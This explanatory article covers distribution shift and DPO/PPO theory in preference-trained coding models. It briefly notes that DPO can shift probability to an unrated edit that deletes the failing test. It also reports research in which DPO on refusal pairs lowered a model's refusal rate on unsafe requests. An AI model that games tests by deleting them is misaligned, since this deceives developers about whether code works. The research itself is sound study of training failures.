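# Distribution shift between fine-tuning data and deployment prompts in preference-trained coding models

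## How coding models are trained and where the mismatch enters

A coding model is a large language model trained to write, change and explain computer programs. Programmers use it through a chat window, a code editor or an agent, which is software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit a project by itself. Developers first train the model on a very large body of existing code and text (pretraining). They then train it to imitate the answers in curated request-answer pairs (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). After that, preference training pushes the model towards answers that a person, another model or an automatic check has rated as better.

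Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Coding models face it because the requests in SFT and preference data come largely from other language models, public repositories and programming contests, while deployment prompts come from developers in the middle of their work. A deployment prompt is the request a released model receives, together with the attached code, history and tool descriptions. A model that answers the training requests well may not answer the developers' requests well. No published study appears to measure this difference directly for a preference-trained coding model and tie it to reliability. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related cases, and its relevance depends heavily on the case.

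### One model from start to finish

In *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of open 8-billion-parameter models, ByteDance's Seed team described its training data in more detail than most developers do. The family's instruct model, meant for answering requests, went through all the usual training stages.

For pretraining, the team collected code from GitHub and pages from web archives. Removing duplicates and files with syntax errors cut the GitHub material by about 98%. The team then had another language model grade 222,066 files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, trained a small scoring model on those grades, and dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of the files. The model trained on 6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Most of this material contains no prompt in the ordinary sense, since the model only learns to continue a file or fill a gap in the middle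 of it. Commits, the recorded changes to a project, are an exception. The team used 74 million of them to train the model to predict the change from the commit message, the project's README, its directory listing and the five most relevant files. Human programmers wrote both the message and the change, but they wrote the message for colleagues after finishing the work, not as a request to a machine.

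At the SFT stage, the team assembled about 3 million instruction-response pairs, most of them written by language models. The main technique, OSS-Instruct, gives a model a snippet of real code and asks it to invent a programming task inspired by the snippet. The snippets came from GitHub, notebooks, Markdown files and StackExchange discussions, the last three of which pair code with people's explanations of it. The team knew that instructions produced this way tend to be tidy and complete, while real ones are more casual and varied. It therefore collected writing styles from public datasets, blended pairs of them into new styles, and had instructions rewritten to match. It also added code-related conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot.

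The team then discarded responses with syntax errors, responses that a judging model scored low on correctness, and tasks that scored below 3 out of 10 for difficulty. Filtering responses also filters prompts, because a prompt is dropped when its response fails. Hard tasks had more faulty responses, so the quality filters removed them disproportionately. To keep more hard tasks, the team had a model write a solution and unit tests (small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended), run both in a sandbox, and revise until the tests passed or the attempts ran out. The team did not restore the easy tasks it had discarded, though developers presumably still ask easy questions.

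For preference training, the team selected code generation and reasoning prompts, sampled hundreds of the model's responses to each, and ran them against unit tests. The passing and failing responses supplied about 20,000 pairs, mostly on difficult problems. The team then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses ranked pairs without a separate reward model. After release, developers write the prompts and receive the model's responses directly.

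### Making instruction data for code

Other developers combine the same ingredients in different proportions. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for coding agents with a heavy "mid-training" stage between pretraining and SFT. For this stage, the team turned pull requests (proposed changes to a project, usually with a discussion attached) into tasks. The request is the linked issue or, if there is none, the pull request's title and description. The team undid the patch to restore the faulty code, added retrieved files to provide a realistic mix of useful and useless context, and used the original edit as the answer. The model trains on these examples before SFT, but they have the same format as SFT pairs.

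The team also introduced bugs into working projects, kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and removing it made them pass again, and generated an issue description for each one kept. This produced roughly 800,000 tasks. A larger Qwen model then worked through synthetic tasks in several agent frameworks, and the team kept its successful runs as demonstrations. For SFT itself, a simulated user ran the code or commands in each proposed answer, and the team discarded answers that did not advance the task.

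Other coding models are trained similarly. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes using models to generate data, with execution checks, for tasks from database queries to repository-scale engineering. The number of SFT tokens is close to the number of pretraining tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a data mix whose custom part combines human-written prompts with instructions from stronger teacher models. The custom part also includes full recordings of multi-step coding work, with edits, tool calls and test outcomes. The developers made these recordings in a harness, the software around a coding agent that supplies its tools, system prompt and context.

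Whatever the source of the pairs, SFT minimises the same quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the demonstrated response, which has $|y|$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. The model, or "policy", is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it assigns to the demonstrated token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs from the SFT dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$. The loss falls as the demonstrated response becomes more probable, but it does not measure whether a program runs. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) makes this criticism of plain fine-tuning, and its method adds a reward for the share of unit tests passed.

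### Who rates the answers

In classic preference training, people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. This is slow for code, and readers can easily miss bugs, so developers have found other ways to judge responses.

Another language model can do the rating. Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUltraFeedback*, took 10,000 instructions from a synthetic collection that models had produced by rewriting simpler instructions into harder ones. They assigned 2,000 instructions to each of five qualities: instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability and style. Four models, picked at random from a pool of 14, answered each instruction, and GPT-3.5 scored all four answers from 1 to 5 with a written reason. The team then paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones to train CodeLlama-7B-Instruct. That model was in the pool, but a random draw of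 four includes it for only about 29% of the instructions, so on the rest it learned from comparisons among other models' answers.

Tests give a different sort of label, based only on whether the program behaves correctly. Models can write these tests too. The Qwen team generated candidate tests with its own models and kept those on which independently generated solutions most agreed. Where tests are missing, a learned scorer can replace them. *CodeScaler* (2026), for example, uses a reward model for code instead of execution during training.

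Tests are also the basis of pass@k, the usual metric for coding models, which is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ generated programs passes the tests. To estimate it, evaluators commonly generate $n \ge k$ programs per problem, count the number $c$ that pass, and average $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs picked at random from the $n$ all fail. The case $k=1$, where the expression reduces to $c/n$, is closest to a developer asking once.

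Finally, rewards can come from users' behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this approach at Cursor, the company behind a widely used code editor with an agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The signals they track include whether an agent's edit stays in the codebase and whether the user follows up with a complaint. Users don't fill in ratings, so the label is a guess about their satisfaction based on what they do next.

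### From ratings to a trained model

A reward model converts comparisons into scores. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the quality of response $y$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the judge has a 50% chance of preferring either response. If one reward is a point higher, that response has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers fit $r$ so that these probabilities match the labels.

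They then train the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is its distribution of responses to $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is usually the SFT model. The objective penalises departures from it, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses the policy generates. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The positive number $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. Proximal policy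 optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning (RL) method, is commonly used to optimise this objective. The model generates responses during training, receives scores for them, and shifts probability towards the ones that scored well.

DPO reaches the same objective by algebra. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, sets out the steps. The policy that solves the penalised problem has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Let $h(x,y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between this policy's probability for $y$ and the reference model's. Solving for the reward then gives $r(x,y)=\beta\,h(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Put this into the preference probability and $Z(x)$, which nobody could compute in practice, cancels, because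 both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on pairs, in which $h_\theta$ is the same log-ratio for the model being trained:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_c)-h_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ is the dataset of ranked pairs, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The loss drops to about 0.63. It drops by the same amount if the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one becomes one-eighth as likely, because the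 loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. In the second case, probability has moved to responses outside the pair, which nobody rated. This is one way DPO can fail outside its data.

### Prompt shift, response shift and a changed right answer

Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from a training set, so a mismatch can enter when deployment prompts follow a different distribution. This difference is called prompt shift. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is also averaged over training prompts, so it does not directly restrain the policy on prompts unlike those. Prompt shift can arise separately at the SFT and preference stages, since the two often use different prompts. The Qwen team keeps its SFT and RL prompts disjoint to stop information leaking from one stage to the next. Disjoint sets can still share a distribution, so this precaution neither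 creates nor prevents prompt shift.

Response shift is a difference between the responses a model would produce and those in its training data. It can be large even when the prompts match perfectly, as when CodeLlama learns from pairs in which both programs came from other models. The remedy is to train on on-policy data, which consists of responses generated by the current version of the model. PPO is designed to use such data, although generation can lag slightly behind the updates. DPO on a fixed set of pairs does not use on-policy data throughout training, even if the model generated the pairs itself. ByteDance's team calls its pairs on-policy, and they were when the team sampled them, but the model moves away from them with each update. On-policy sampling does not address prompt shift, because the training prompts can still differ from users' requests.

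Both kinds of shift concern coverage, the extent to which training data include the prompts and responses that matter in use. What counts as correct can also change while both distributions stay the same. If a library's maintainers remove a function, a program that calls it may have earned full marks in training but should now earn none for the same prompt. The same problem arises when training rewards any patch that passes the tests, but a developer rejects one for rewriting half the file. More data labeled by the old standard would only reinforce that standard. The instruction "fix the failing test" requires different edits in different projects because the attached code, which is part of the prompt, differs. This is a difference in prompts rather than a change in what counts as correct.

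Two other gaps get confused with these. Benchmark prompts can differ from real prompts, which distorts measurements of a model even if its training prompts were representative. Training on chats with one request and one answer also differs from work with tools, where each command's output is added to the context for the next step, so an agent that opens the wrong file changes its own next prompt.

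### One request in two forms

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, includes a task from a real session by one of the company's engineers. The engineer reports that "scoring attempt 2 and attempt 3 succeeded" but that there is still an error at the end about failure after three attempts. The engineer then links to 35 lines of a TypeScript file with the words "check if there is some bug in this", points to the logs, and asks for a fix. The cause is a build tool that mistranslates one language feature, so the error from an early attempt carries over into later ones and reappears after they succeed. The logs also contain unrelated warnings.

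A fully specified training prompt about the same symptom might read:

> The TypeScript function `runWithRetry(task, maxRetries)` below should return the result of the first successful attempt and throw an error only if every attempt fails. It currently throws the error from an earlier attempt even when a later one succeeds, because `lastError` is never reset. Correct the function without changing its signature. It must pass two tests: a task that fails once and then succeeds returns its value, and a task that always fails throws its final error.

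| | Specified training prompt | Developer's message |
|---|---|---|
| Information | States the intended behaviour, the cause and the test for success | Gives a symptom and a suspicion; the cause is unknown and the suspected lines are not the root of it |
| Style | Complete sentences, one self-contained task | Clipped and lower-case, with a pasted error message |
| Attached code | The whole function and nothing else | A link into a longer file, in a project with its own build tools |
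| Tools | None needed | File search, a shell and production logs |
| History | None | Earlier messages and recently opened files may bear on the request |

Rewriting the training prompt in a careless style would remove only one of the differences in this table. The prompt would still contain the relevant information, whereas the hard part of handling the engineer's request is finding it. The typed message is also only a fraction of what the model receives. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the prompt in Cursor's product includes a system message, a specification of the tool-call format, information on recent files, the user's past messages and the current task. Differences in any of these count towards prompt shift.

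### What preference training means in 2026

A few years ago, "preference-trained" meant trained on ranked pairs, with either a reward model and PPO or, from 2023, DPO. Lambert lists several open models from the second half of 2025 that still used DPO or a close relative, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, but thinks this approach produces a solid model rather than the best one, since most laboratories now have the resources for more elaborate methods. In coding, those methods rely heavily on RL with rewards from tests.

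Passing a test is not strictly a preference, but in practice developers mix the two kinds of signal. ByteDance's team used tests to form its DPO pairs. The Qwen team has a judging model rank sampled responses by accuracy, usefulness and conversational style, then feeds the ranking into SFT, with no DPO step. Its later RL stage rewards completed software tasks and penalises malformed tool calls and overlong runs. For Composer 2, Cursor's researchers combined rewards for solution quality with rewards for coding style and communication. "Preference-trained" is therefore best read broadly, as covering any training that favours better-rated responses, and it helps to identify what produced the ratings in each case.

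The prompts have changed along with the rewards. Cursor's researchers run RL inside a copy of the product's own harness, on tasks chosen to resemble common uses, and say they want to keep training close to deployment. (The product is now called Grok Build and keeps that harness, according to Bonifacic (2026), *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Many of the tasks are still artificial. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes having an agent delete a feature from a working codebase, then rewarding the model for rebuilding it until the tests pass. The codebase is real, but the request doesn't come from a developer. The same post describes a training signal that uses neither preference pairs nor tests. The trainers insert a short hint at the point where the model went wrong, then train the model without the hint to match the probabilities it produces with it.

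The starting point of training has also become harder to identify. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes further RL at Cognition on Kimi K2.7, a model from another laboratory that had already gone through extensive RL. Comparing that product's training prompts with its deployment prompts would require records from both companies.

Coding models are now also trained on data from deployment. Jackson and colleagues draw rewards from live sessions, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data for a later model included trillions of tokens of interactions between users, codebases and tools. These past prompts can still differ from current ones because developers wrote them for an earlier model, and Cursor's researchers note that people give agents longer and different tasks as the agents improve.

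## What theory predicts outside the training data

### Prompt shift as a weighted average

Suppose prompts fall into a few types and a model succeeds at a fixed rate on each. Its expected success is then the average of those rates, weighted by how often each type occurs. Let $p_k$ be the share of type $k$ among training prompts, $q_k$ its share among deployment prompts, and $s_k$ the model's success rate on it. Expected success in deployment is

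$$S_q=\sum_k q_k\,s_k=\sum_k p_k\,w_k\,s_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

In the following invented example, a full prompt states the intended behaviour and includes the code, while a terse prompt describes a symptom in a line or two.

| Prompt type | Share in training | Share in deployment | Success rate | Weight $w_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 12% | 60% | 0.133 |
| Terse | 10% | 88% | 45% | 8.8 |

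Expected success is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 45% = 58.5% on the training mix and 0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 45% = 46.8% on the deployment mix. The model's success rate on each prompt type is the same in both. Expected success drops by 11.7 points because terse prompts rise from 10% to 88% of the total and success on them is 15 points lower (0.78 × 15 = 11.7). A shift between types that the model handles equally well would not change expected success.

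The ratios $w_k$ are importance weights. A developer who has only training prompts can count each full one 0.133 times and each terse one 8.8 times, and so estimate success on the deployment mix. The same weights can multiply the training loss, so that the model learns more from the terse prompts. The price is noisier results, because a few examples now count for most of the total. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

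$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 1,000 training examples, 900 have weight 0.133 and 100 have weight 8.8. The weights add up to about 1,000 and their squares to about 7,760. The effective sample size is the square of the first sum divided by the second, 1,000,000/7,760, or about 129. An estimate of the success rate from these weighted examples has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for an estimate from 1,000 deployment prompts.

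Weighting also assumes that the model's success rate on each type of prompt is the same in training and deployment. A terse training prompt that a language model made by shortening a full one may be easier than a terse message from a developer who doesn't know the cause of the bug. Weighting may also have little effect on a very flexible model. If the model can fit every training example perfectly, the loss on each is zero whatever its weight, so the same solutions remain optimal.

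Reweighting fails if the training set has no terse prompts at all, because the weight would be 0.88 divided by zero and there would be no examples to apply it to. The data would then be compatible with any success rate on terse prompts, so overall success in deployment could be anywhere between 7.2% and 95.2%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption, which reweighting cannot provide, about how the model generalises from full prompts to terse ones. Such an assumption may well be reasonable for a model with broad pretraining.

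### Why DPO allows more solutions than PPO

Response shift can cause problems even on a single prompt. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the policies that the two methods can produce from the same preference data. In their theorem, "PPO" means fitting a reward model to the data and then maximising the penalised reward exactly. Every policy this produces also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be produced this way.

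The first half follows from the algebra behind DPO. Any policy $\pi$ implies a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of that implied reward. So no policy can have a DPO loss below the lowest reward-model loss. The PPO solution for a best-fitting reward implies that same reward, up to a constant for each prompt that cancels when two responses are compared, so it also reaches the lowest DPO loss.

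Xu and colleagues illustrate the second half using an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (in no data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive. The loss is therefore zero even if $a$ is 0.1 and the remaining 0.9 goes to $y_3$. PPO cannot produce this policy because its solution multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor that depends on the reward, so $y_3$, which has reference probability zero, stays at zero. In a coding version of the example, $y_1$ might be a patch that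 fixes a bug, $y_2$ a patch that doesn't, and $y_3$ an edit that deletes the failing test.

The team also ran a small simulation with eight prompts, eight responses and preference data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but the penalty for diverging from the reference model kept PPO from favouring them.

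### How much depends on the example's assumptions

A neural network with a softmax output never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so training can approach the minimum but not reach it. With $\beta=0.1$, reducing the loss in the three-response example to 0.01 would require the rejected response to be about $10^{-20}$ times as likely as the chosen one. Developers normally stop training long before that, and the theorem does not predict what policy the model will have when they stop. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *3D-Properties*, that the theorem describes the end point of training but not the path to it.

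The reference model's zero probability matters more, because a real language model gives almost every string some probability. Any policy that also does so is the exact optimum for the reward function it implies. If the reward model could be any function, PPO could therefore reach these policies too, and the strict difference between the methods would disappear. In practice, bounded reward scores protect PPO, and so may the reward model's ability to generalise sensibly to responses it hasn't seen.

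That protection can fail as well. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reward model mistakenly scores $y_3$ one point above $y_1$, and it scores $y_2$ one point below $y_1$. With $\beta=0.1$, the one-point error multiplies the odds of $y_3$ against $y_1$ by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the optimal policy gives $y_3$ about 98% of the probability.

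The example has only one pair, but Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for many pairs in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, with all reference probabilities positive. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own adjustable parameter. A policy then approaches the minimum loss if the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero while every chosen response keeps some probability, however little. Almost all of the probability can go to responses outside the data. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but not whether the policy is optimal. Real models share parameters between responses, so the assumption of separate parameters is too pessimistic, though Fisch and colleagues argue that a model with billions of parameters, trained on one label per pair, comes fairly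 close to it.

When judges disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. If nine judges in ten prefer $y_1$, with $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, that ratio is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one, so disagreement limits it only weakly. Labels from unit tests remove even this weak limit, since a passing program always beats a failing one unless the tests are unreliable. The case of perfectly consistent labels may therefore fit code better than chat.

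Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-response example lets DPO's implied reward be arbitrarily wrong and needs an unbounded true reward for its labels to be consistent. In their stronger counterexample, the true reward is bounded and DPO's implied reward is accurate, on average, for the responses the reference model produces. This example also has three responses, and the reference model never produces the third. The implied reward is too low by the same small amount $\delta$ on the first two. Each of them then gets $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times its optimal probability, and the third gets the remaining $1-e^{-\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability to the third response, and an error of 0.1 moves 63%. The error does not change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between two implied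 rewards.

Song and colleagues conclude that DPO's score on the penalised objective can be minus infinity. This result depends on the reference model's probability being exactly zero, which makes the KL penalty infinite. If that probability were tiny but positive, the 63% would be almost unchanged.

Early stopping limits the damage, but Fisch and colleagues show that it involves a compromise. In a simplified model that ignores word order, the chosen response loses probability faster when it resembles the rejected one. Stopping early enough for similar pairs may therefore leave the model undertrained on distinct ones. Penalizing the model for giving low probability to the reference model's responses creates an optimum at finite values, so training no longer has to stop early to avoid the extreme policies.

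### Why preferred responses can become less likely

A milder version of the extreme policies occurs in ordinary training runs, where the chosen responses often become less likely even as the loss falls. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as the same answer in different words, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

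The team produced the catastrophic kind by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Long responses and conflicts between training examples can't explain this, because the answers were one word long and there was only one training example.

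One explanation is based on how a model chooses the next word. The model computes a vector for the text so far (the hidden embedding) and compares it with a vector for each word. Training on a preference pair pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, what they have in common cancels out, and the remaining direction may point towards something else.

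An invented two-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "No" less likely. The word vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1.5, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −1). A small step of the hidden embedding in that direction changes the words' scores in proportion to −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". The step raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", which reduces the loss, but it raises "Yes" relative to both. If the starting probabilities are 0.6 for "No", 0.1 for "Never" and 0.3 for "Yes", the probability of "No" falls. Full training also changes the word vectors, which can strengthen or weaken this effect.

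For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for each pair, called CHES. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of response $y$, with $y_c$ chosen and $y_r$ rejected as before:

$$\text{CHES}(y_c,y_r)=\langle H(y_c),H(y_r)\rangle-\lVert H(y_c)\rVert^2$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score predicts more displacement. The team tested this by training separate models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the score ranking. Models trained on higher-scoring groups lost more probability on the chosen responses. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses. A passing and a failing program may differ by one character, but that similarity alone is not good evidence that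 the pair causes displacement.

The most practical result came from training models to refuse unsafe requests. The team sampled pairs of responses from each model, labelled refusals as better, and trained with DPO. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, with a similar drop on held-out ones. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so much of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. The training and test prompts matched and the model generated the responses itself, so displacement can occur without prompt shift or the response shift that comes from using another model's answers.

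Yan and colleagues differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and find that the rejected response's gradient is larger by the factor $\pi(y_c\mid x)/\pi(y_r\mid x)$. If the chosen response has probability 0.2 and the rejected one 0.002, the factor is 100. They argue that as the rejected response's probability collapses, training can no longer raise the chosen response's probability, and probability shifts from both to unseen responses. In a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, the chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, while the unseen responses gained. The effect was mildest when both responses started with a high probability, as on-policy responses typically do.

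The factor of 100 is less alarming than it looks because it comes from measuring changes in probability. Measured in log-probability, the two gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. The stronger part of the argument is that the two responses share tokens and parameters, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' analysis.

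Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, measured the same overlap in a Llama 3 8B model after SFT. For 71.4% of test pairs in a public chat dataset, a step that made the rejected response less likely also made the chosen one less likely. Giving the rejected response less weight in the loss therefore usually keeps the chosen one from losing as much probability, but their theorem shows that this also tends to reduce the margin between the two.

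It can also be correct for the preferred response's probability to fall. If both responses in a pair are poor, a good model should produce neither. Song and colleagues argue this using three responses described by two features. Their printed numbers give the highest reward to a response already in the data, but the argument holds if the best response is the missing one. Suppose the rewards are 10, 5.5 and 1, each response starts with probability one third, and the data compare only the second with the third. The second response's features are exactly halfway between those of the other two. A model whose reward is linear in the features learns from this comparison that the second response is worth 4.5 points more than the third, which implies that the first is worth 4.5 more than the second. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the unseen first response 99% and cuts the preferred second response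 to about 1%.

In their simulations with 100 responses and shared features, DPO and online RL both lowered the probability of preferred responses and raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not in the data. With 500 responses and no shared features, however, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses without any information about whether they were good. Likelihood displacement is therefore a reason to check what the model now produces, but it does not prove that training has failed.

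### What coverage results prove

Preference comparisons provide little information about the quality of responses outside the data unless the data cover something related. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), DPO's success depends on which responses the data-collecting policy produces, even with infinitely many pairs. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) frames learning from stored pairs in the same way. Because the responses come from one distribution and the guarantee concerns another, a proof needs an assumption that relates the two.

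Song and colleagues distinguish two such assumptions. Global coverage means that, for some number $C$, no policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does. Under this condition, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implied reward on the reference model's responses. Without this condition, DPO can fail as it does in the counterexample with the missing third response.

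Global coverage is unattainable in practice for a language model with no further restrictions. It must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the same response, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so $C$ must be at least that large. Shared features can greatly reduce this requirement, but only if the model generalises through them.

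Online RL needs only local coverage, which limits the ratio only for policies close to the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the optimal policy has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most $2R'/\beta$, so more distant policies don't matter. The guarantee has the same form as DPO's, with a smaller constant, but that constant can still be huge. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL limit is 20, which can allow ratios of hundreds of millions.

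In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when the training data change as the model learns. In their on-policy version of DPO, the current model generates each new batch of response pairs, a judge labels them, and the model trains on them. After a large enough batch, the updated model is closer to the target policy and its responses cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative. Their coverage number $C$ compares how much response features vary under the target policy with how much they vary under the policy that generates the data. A large $C$ means the data vary little in some of the ways that the target policy's responses do.

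In the worst case, any method restricted to pairs from the starting model provably needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to get within distance $\varepsilon$ of the target's parameters. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the start. With $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constant factors, the fixed dataset needs about a million pairs and the on-policy method about 39,000. Both still need around 10,000 pairs to get started, so on-policy sampling does not make up for a starting model that almost never produces a good response.

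The result assumes that the model's adjustments are linear in known features, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the judge is exact. With a flawed judge, training converges to the judge's preferences, which for a coding model may be whatever the unit tests reward.

Other theoretical work suggests that this advantage for PPO is not general. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO and the two-stage method of reward model plus RL reach the same optimum if data are unlimited and both the policy and reward models can represent the right answer. The two-stage method does at least as well as DPO when only the policy model is too limited, and DPO does at least as well when only the reward model is.

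The two-stage method can do better when data is limited, because rewards can be simpler than policies. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ samples, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can achieve an error of about $(k\log d)/n$. For 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 10,000 samples, these are 0.1 and 0.007, ignoring constant factors. Whether rewards for code are this simple needs to be tested.

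### Prompts in the coverage results

The results of Song and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues use one fixed distribution of prompts, both for training and for judging the result. So does Kim and colleagues' comparison of on-policy DPO with a fixed dataset. These results cover response shift and leave out prompt shift. The two can be combined by asking how much more common a prompt-response pair is in use than in the training data. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of prompt $x$ in training and deployment, and let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the distribution that supplied the training responses:

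$$\frac{q(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)}{p(x)\,\mu(y\mid x)}=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\times\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

The first factor is the importance weight, which is how many times as common a prompt is in deployment as in training. In the invented example, it is 8.8 for terse prompts, assuming the mix of prompts within each type stays the same. If a response to one of these prompts is also 10 times as likely from the model as in the training data, the prompt-response pair is 88 times as common in deployment as in training. Sampling fresh responses from the model brings this second factor towards 1, but the first stays at 8.8 through any number of rounds until someone changes the prompts.

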